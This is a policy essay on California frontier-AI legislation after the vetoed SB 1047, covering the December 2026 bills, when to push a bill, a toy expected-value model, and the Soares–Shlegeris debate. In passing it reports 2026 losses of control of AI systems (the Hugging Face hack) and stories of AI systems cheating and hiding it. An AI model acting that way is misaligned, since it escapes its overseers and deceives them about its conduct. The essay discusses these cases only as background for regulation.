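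Legislators introduced the stronger bills when the new session opened on December 7. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would amend SB 53 to cover losses of control like those of the summer. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and would have to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally. The state would place evaluators inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. The Office of Emergency Services, which could do little about the hack, would gain the power to issue emergency orders to contain an incident.

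State Senator Josh Becker, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act with Bonta as a sponsor. The bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. It would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers could devote to such work, and require them to wait before using a new model to train others. They would also publish monthly reports, checked by independent evaluators, on how much computing went to safety and how much to making models more capable. The Office of Emergency Services would review the limits every quarter. Becker told reporters that the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them.

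The bills senators introduced that day would together establish a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and ensure emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). None of the new bills in either house had gone through a committee by the second week of December. SB 1047 and SB 53 both lost a good deal between introduction and their final votes.

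### Whether these bills come from SB 1047

AB 1 revives several parts of the vetoed SB 1047, including risk assessments before release, quick incident reports, outside checks on a company's work, and broader protection for whistleblowers. Its embedded evaluators go further than SB 1047's yearly audits, and an emergency order from a state office would be faster than the court injunction SB 1047 relied on. But Bauer-Kahan presents AB 1 as a repair to SB 53 and gives the Hugging Face hack as the reason, and her summary does not mention SB 1047.

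Becker's bill draws much less on SB 1047, which used computation to decide which models the law covered, whereas Becker would ration computation itself. His bill is closer to the pacing proposal from September and to the warning in Ziosi's report that California must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

The bills share people with the 2024 campaign. Encode AI co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, and now sponsors both AB 1 and Becker's bill. The other advocacy group behind both new bills is Secure AI Project, which joined for SB 53. Bauer-Kahan leads the committee that examined both of Wiener's bills. Some of the expertise has also moved into state government and the companies. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works for the Office of Emergency Services. Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI. But not all of the coalition's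 founding members have returned. Neither the Center for AI Safety Action Fund nor Economic Security California Action is a named sponsor of the December bills, and Wiener is leaving for Congress.

The history of individual requirements helps to separate the influence of SB 1047 from that of the incidents. Proposals for outside audits continued after SB 1047. Newsom's experts recommended independent checks, an Assembly committee put audits into SB 53 for a few weeks, and legislators introduced SB 813 and AB 1405 in early 2025, more than a year before the hack. Since no emergency prompted these proposals, they probably owed something to the people who had argued for audits in 2024.

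The shutdown duty disappeared from Wiener's bills after the veto, and most of its supporters in 2026 were new to the idea. In July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a federal bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026)). Newsom took up the same idea in September. The incidents explain the three politicians' interest better than SB 1047 does, since they could have thought of an off switch without it.

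Incident reporting falls between the two. A federal bill called FRONTIER would use the same 72-hour deadline as SB 1047, and three of the four types of event it covers would have to be reported even if they caused no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long discussed AI risk. California legislators had already written a similar rule in 2024 and given it up in 2025. They decided to try again because of the hack, and Encode AI's staff, who had spent two years on the subject, could help them start drafting at once.

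## When to push a high-profile bill, and how much to ask for

Wiener introduced SB 1047 before a frontier model had caused any serious incident, while California legislators wrote their December 2026 bills in response to several such incidents. Advocates tend to take one of four positions on when to push a bill and how much to ask for. Some would push early, before opponents organise, and others would wait until an incident or a jump in AI's abilities makes a law easier to pass. Some would push a bill that may well fail, because a lost campaign can teach and recruit people, and others would pass a small law and extend it later.

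### Pushing before opponents organise

People who want to push early usually assume that opposition takes time to form, so a bill faces the least opposition in its first year. Leicht thought SB 1047 had this advantage. Supporters of pushing early also assume that early rules last, and Newsom's expert group agreed that they do.

Bommasani and colleagues used the internet as their example. Its designers wrote the first protocols for a small community of users who trusted one another. In 1976 an academic article documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to make systems more secure, but the basic design stayed the same. By 2002 commercial providers, governments, copyright holders and ordinary users all had a stake in the network, and the chance to make its basic design secure had passed. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that "policy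 windows do not remain open indefinitely". A policy window is a limited period in which events and political conditions make a law unusually easy to pass. They did not claim to know whether the people who fear the most extreme risks from AI are right, but said that if they are, the consequences of doing nothing now are extremely serious.

Early mistakes also last. SB 1047 fixed its $100 million cost threshold in statute. According to the same report, within months of the veto developers were getting large improvements by using more computing power while a model runs, and DeepSeek showed that the cost of building a model of a given ability was falling. Some capable models might therefore have escaped the law soon after it took effect. Still, a flawed early law is less dangerous than a flawed early network, because a legislature can amend a statute by majority vote and nobody can redesign the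 internet that way.

The assumption about opponents held up poorly in 2024. SB 1047 passed the Senate almost unopposed because it came early, but the industry organised within a few months, and the legislative process takes longer than that. Advocates can probably surprise an industry in the first committees, but not by the time a bill reaches the governor.

### Waiting for an incident or a jump in capability

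The summer of 2026 is good evidence for waiting. Within a few months of the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI had asked for a stricter law, Newsom was promoting a kill switch, and legislators were proposing measures that went well beyond SB 1047. Nothing advocates did in 2024 got so many powerful people to act so quickly.

But nobody can choose the incident. Bommasani and colleagues quote an international scientific report on the "evidence dilemma". Rules based on limited evidence may be useless or unnecessary, but if AI abilities leap suddenly, a government that has waited for better evidence may no longer be able to reduce the risk. The hack was a warning with no reported injuries. A pandemic started with a model's help would also open a policy window, but no one would choose to wait for it.

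Somebody also has to have a bill ready when there is a political opportunity to pass it. In 2026 legislators had a statute to amend and advocates who had worked on the subject for more than two years, and they would have had neither if everyone had waited. Even with those advantages, their main response is unlikely to take effect until about a year and a half after the hack, and models will have improved a lot by then.

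Waiting to push a bill also helps its opponents. The same AI advances that alarm legislators make AI companies richer, and by 2026 investors were financing super PACs that had not existed two years earlier. But the industry also split, and Anthropic's funding for the other side partly offsets this disadvantage.

One argument for waiting is that existing law already covers a good deal. The student who released the Morris worm in 1988 became the first person convicted under a federal computer crime law passed two years earlier, and California sued OpenAI over the hack without needing SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues agree that courts tend to step in when legislatures don't, but they point out that lawsuits come after the harm and deal with one case at a time.

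### Pushing a bill that may fail

The argument for risking failure is that even a losing campaign leaves behind draft text, experienced staff, new supporters and a public record of who opposed the bill and why. SB 53's drafters reused clauses from SB 1047, two of SB 1047's three sponsors also backed SB 53, and eight members of Congress are on record in a letter calling the risks hypothetical.

However, much of the benefit came from nearly winning. Newsom appointed his expert group because he had to explain a veto. If SB 1047 had died in its first committee, he would have had no veto to explain, and Anthropic would have had no reason to negotiate over the text. Advocates who bring a bill they expect to lose may get little of this benefit, and they would be asking legislators to take a difficult vote for nothing.

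Wiener had already tried something like this with housing. He made three major attempts to have the state override local limits on building near public transport, according to CEQA Developments' *Third Time's a Charm* (2025). SB 827 failed in 2018, and SB 50 lost a Senate floor vote in January 2020. Newsom signed the third bill, SB 79, on October 10, 2025, eleven days after he signed SB 53. SB 79 allows buildings of five to eight storeys near light rail and rapid bus lines, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Newsom signs sweeping transit housing bill*.

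The narrow votes for SB 79 make it a less impressive example of failure leading to success. It passed the Senate by 21 to 8, with 21 votes needed, and the Assembly by 43 to 19, with 41 needed. After seven years, Wiener had no votes to spare in the Senate. Talerico (2025) reported in *This bill has been hailed a 'landmark' victory for California YIMBYs* that the bill went through more than a dozen amendments and survived two hostile committee chairs. The earlier defeats may have taught Wiener how to pass such a bill, but it was still difficult.

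Wiener's explanation was that "politics have shifted since I began this journey" (Devulapalli and Swan, 2025). His failed bills may have helped to shift them, but so may years of high rents and long commutes. Selection bias is also a problem. People remember SB 827 as a first step only because SB 79 passed, while many other bills fail and never come back, and few people write about the lessons from those.

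The two subjects differ in ways that matter for the comparison:

- The early housing bills failed in the legislature, where Wiener had to win over dozens of members worried about local control. SB 1047 had comfortable majorities and failed because of one governor, which may be why its successor took one year and not seven.
- SB 79 still does what SB 827 set out to do, despite all the amendments. Wiener kept his main demand on housing and waited for the votes, while on AI he got a law quickly by dropping most of what he had asked for.
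- A housing shortage does damage every year, but builders can still build the missing homes later. If a law on frontier AI arrives after the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, no one can make up for the delay.

The housing example also suggests that the same politician has to keep trying. Wiener introduced all three transit bills and both AI bills, but from January 2027 somebody else will have to lead on AI in Sacramento.

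Newsom was the only obstacle left in 2024, so after his veto some of SB 1047's supporters discussed going around him with a ballot measure. Others pleaded with them not to. Californians can pass a law by direct vote, and the governor cannot veto it. SB 1047 had polled well, so a measure might have won. But it would have needed hundreds of thousands of signatures, and the next statewide general election was in November 2026, more than a year after Newsom signed SB 53.

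The industry could also have spent far more on advertising than the sponsors. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and similar companies spent about $200 million on a successful ballot measure about the legal status of their drivers. Support in the polls might not have survived a campaign of that size. The legislature also cannot amend a law that voters have passed unless the measure allows it or voters approve the change. This is a serious drawback for rules on AI. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, for example, looked too narrow within a year.

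The threat of a ballot measure might have been more useful than the measure itself. California's legislature passed its 2018 privacy law to get the property developer Alastair Mactaggart to withdraw a stricter proposal from the ballot. AI safety advocates could have tried the same tactic in 2025, but they would have needed the money to make the threat credible.

### A toy model

Whether to push a bill now or wait depends on how failure would affect the next attempt, as a small calculation shows. All its numbers are assumptions, though the first matches the odds prediction markets gave SB 1047 the day before the veto.

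Suppose a bill has a 0.33 chance of becoming law if advocates push it now, and a 0.5 chance if they wait a year. If they push now and fail, they can try again a year later, with an unknown chance *q*. We can compare the two choices by the expected number of years under a law, up to some horizon after which the law stops mattering. The horizon could be the date when Congress overrides state laws, or when AI becomes so powerful that a state law makes no difference.

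| | 5-year horizon | 20-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Wait a year | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 19 = 9.5 |
| Push now, first attempt | 0.33 × 5 = 1.65 | 0.33 × 20 = 6.6 |
| Push now, second attempt after failure | 0.67 × *q* × 4 = 2.68*q* | 0.67 × *q* × 19 = 12.73*q* |
| Pushing is better if | *q* > 0.35 ÷ 2.68 ≈ 0.13 | *q* > 2.9 ÷ 12.73 ≈ 0.23 |

With a five-year horizon, waiting would be the better choice only if failure cut the later chance from 0.5 to below about 0.13. With a twenty-year horizon, the threshold is about 0.23.

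Short horizons favour pushing because waiting always loses a year, which is a fifth of a five-year horizon but only a twentieth of a twenty-year one. If the law matters for only two years, pushing gives 0.66 expected years and waiting gives 0.5, so advocates should push even if failure would ruin every later attempt. This is one reason people who expect very powerful AI soon are often impatient with advice to wait for a better moment.

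California passed SB 53 the year after SB 1047 failed. One success isn't enough to determine *q*, but it is nearly four times as likely if *q* was 0.5 as if it was 0.13. If the model is roughly right, the fight probably didn't damage advocates' prospects enough to make waiting the better choice.

But the model gives advocates who push now two attempts and those who wait only one, which favors pushing. Suppose instead that allies and donors will support exactly two attempts, whenever the first one happens, and that a second attempt always has chance *q* of passing. Over five years, waiting is then worth 2 + 1.5*q*, and pushing is better only if *q* is above about 0.30. Over twenty years, waiting is worth 9.5 + 9*q*, and the cut-off rises to about 0.78, so pushing is better only if failure makes the next bill much more likely to pass. If allies and donors will support only a couple of attempts,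 advocates with long horizons should therefore wait for a good moment.

The model also treats all laws as equally strong, but SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047. Suppose a year under SB 53 is worth 40% of a year under SB 1047, and a failed push leaves the chance of passing a later law at 0.5. The second attempt is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which replaces *q* in the model. That value justifies pushing over a five-year horizon, but not a twenty-year one. This assumes that advocates who waited would have got a law as strong as SB 1047. If they would also have got only something like SB 53, waiting is worth just 0.8 over five years and 3.8 over twenty, and pushing is better even without a second attempt.

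Other omissions bias the result in both directions. A year under a law is probably worth more when AI models are more dangerous, so losing the first year may matter less than the model implies. An incident during the wait could raise the chance of passing well above 0.5. The model also leaves out everything outside California, such as New York's borrowing from SB 1047 and the hostility the bill may have caused in Washington.

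### Passing a small law first

In his 2024 blog post *In Support of SB 1047*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the moment a "hinge of history" at which small interventions could have outsized effects. One of his readers expected the bill to be bad, as first attempts at a law usually are, but wanted California to pass it so that the next version could improve on it.

SB 53 fits this argument better than SB 1047 does, because SB 53 left legislators with definitions and a reporting office to build on. Bauer-Kahan could therefore respond to the hack by drafting an amendment instead of an entire regulatory scheme. But no California law passed since SB 53 has extended developers' duties very far.

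Opponents understand the strategy too. In *SB 1047 is Amended* (2024), Dean Ball described the bill as "a light attack on foundational elements of the digital economy", and thought it reasonable to ask whether regulators would stop there. If companies judge a small law by the larger laws it could lead to, they will fight it nearly as hard, and advocates will have made concessions without reducing the opposition much. OpenAI's resistance to SB 53 in 2025 fits this. A small bill can also fail. After SB 50's defeat, Wiener tried a lighter housing bill, SB 902, which passed the Senate in 2020 and then died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, according to the Wikipedia article *California Senate Bill 79*. But California did pass narrower housing laws in 2021 and 2022, which allowed owners to split single-family lots and ended minimum parking requirements near transit.

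A worse outcome would be a small law that passes and then prevents a larger one. Bommasani and colleagues describe how this happened with tobacco. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on cigarette packs saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning, and had fought a South Dakota proposal to put a skull and crossbones on the packs. The weak federal rule then overrode stricter efforts by the states. Congress could do something similar by making SB 53 the national standard and barring states from going further, so advocates have good reason to care about how a federal bill would restrict states, even when they like its requirements for companies.

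How much to cut from a first bill depends on how much of its value would remain. Suppose a bill like SB 53 would have had a 0.6 chance of a signature in 2024, against 0.33 for SB 1047. Ignoring later attempts, the smaller bill was the better choice only if it was worth more than 55% of the larger one (0.33 ÷ 0.6). People who think published safety frameworks are the main benefit would say it was worth much more than that, while people who think the point of SB 1047 was its ban on unreasonably risky releases would say it was worth much less.

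### Asking for more, and saying why

All four positions assume that a bolder bill is harder to pass. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the race to build superintelligent AI, has questioned this. In June 2025 he argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that people who fear that AI could kill everyone should say so plainly, even to politicians.

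Soares advised friends who were drafting SB 1047 to be much more explicit about the threat of extinction and to write rules tough enough to avert it. One of them took the veto as proof that this advice was wrong, since the bill had been slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have passed. Soares drew the opposite lesson. Senator Ted Cruz had warned that regulation would put the United States behind China, and JD Vance had said it would entrench the largest technology companies. To Soares, this showed that politicians thought the rules were for an ordinary young industry. He found that understandable, because people who truly expected everyone to die would presumably ask for more than annual reports.

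He was unfair to the bill in one respect, because SB 1047 also banned unreasonably risky releases and required developers to be able to shut their models down. But he acknowledged that the same events had seemed to confirm both his view and his friend's, so those events could not settle the disagreement.

Soares's new evidence was the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he had written with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five praised it strongly. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 was surprised and began to doubt their own sense of the Overton window, the range of positions people can voice in politics without being dismissed. The endorsements are weak evidence about legislation, because praising a book carries much less political risk than voting for a bill. Soares himself reported that members of Congress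 who liked the book in private would not endorse it in public. His friend also pointed out that bluntness might have failed in 2023 even if it worked in 2025.

The sharpest disagreement came in the comments under Soares's LessWrong post, from Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research and a former employee of Soares's institute. He argued that a more restrictive SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass, and asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have. He also thought that opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable.

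Soares replied that he had wanted a bill that openly addressed extinction and was designed to prevent it, not simply the same bill with more restrictions. He recalled thinking that this would make the bill less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he admitted that hindsight might be affecting his memory. He judged SB 1047's effect on that conversation to be somewhere between neutral and quite bad. He thought it might have turned Cruz and Vance against regulation and hardened the position of leading Democrats such as Newsom and Pelosi. He also suspected that, by avoiding the subject, the bill implied that nobody could mention extinction and be taken seriously.

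Some of these claims have not held up. Newsom signed SB 53 three months later and went further in 2026, so his position did not stay hardened for long. Soares may be closer to the truth about Republicans, but the remarks he quoted from Cruz and Vance were about regulation in general and did not mention SB 1047. The claim that the bill helped keep extinction out of the debate is also hard to accept in full. One of the bill's sponsors was the lobbying arm of the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction, and opponents constantly accused the bill's supporters of believing in science fiction. Still, the bill's text referred to mass casualties and $500 million of damage, and a legislator could have read all of it without learning that some of its authors feared human extinction.

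The evidence so far on what changed people's minds favors Shlegeris, since the largest shift came after the incidents of 2026. But Soares answered that congressional staff were already receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023, and that stories of AI systems cheating and hiding it moved people at least as much as new abilities did. He also credited the people who had spent years explaining the danger in plain terms. Politicians might have seen the hack as an ordinary cybersecurity problem if nobody had told them beforehand what losing control of an AI system could look like.

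Other readers questioned whether a bill's framing matters much. One thought that sensible politicians judge a bill by its likely effects, because they have seen many bills do things their authors did not foresee or admit. Another agreed with Soares that SB 1047 should have been stronger and clearer, but accepted that such a bill was politically impossible and concluded that introducing no bill would have been better.

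Soares and Shlegeris were partly arguing about different things. How much a bill demands is a separate choice from how frankly its supporters describe the danger. A modest reporting law could open by stating that some leading researchers fear human extinction, while supporters of a very strict law could talk only about hackers. Shlegeris's objection applies mainly to strict demands, which give companies more to lose. Frank language doesn't directly cost companies anything, so it is less clear that it would have lost SB 1047 many votes, though it might have put off supporters such as the unions and actors who had joined for other reasons.
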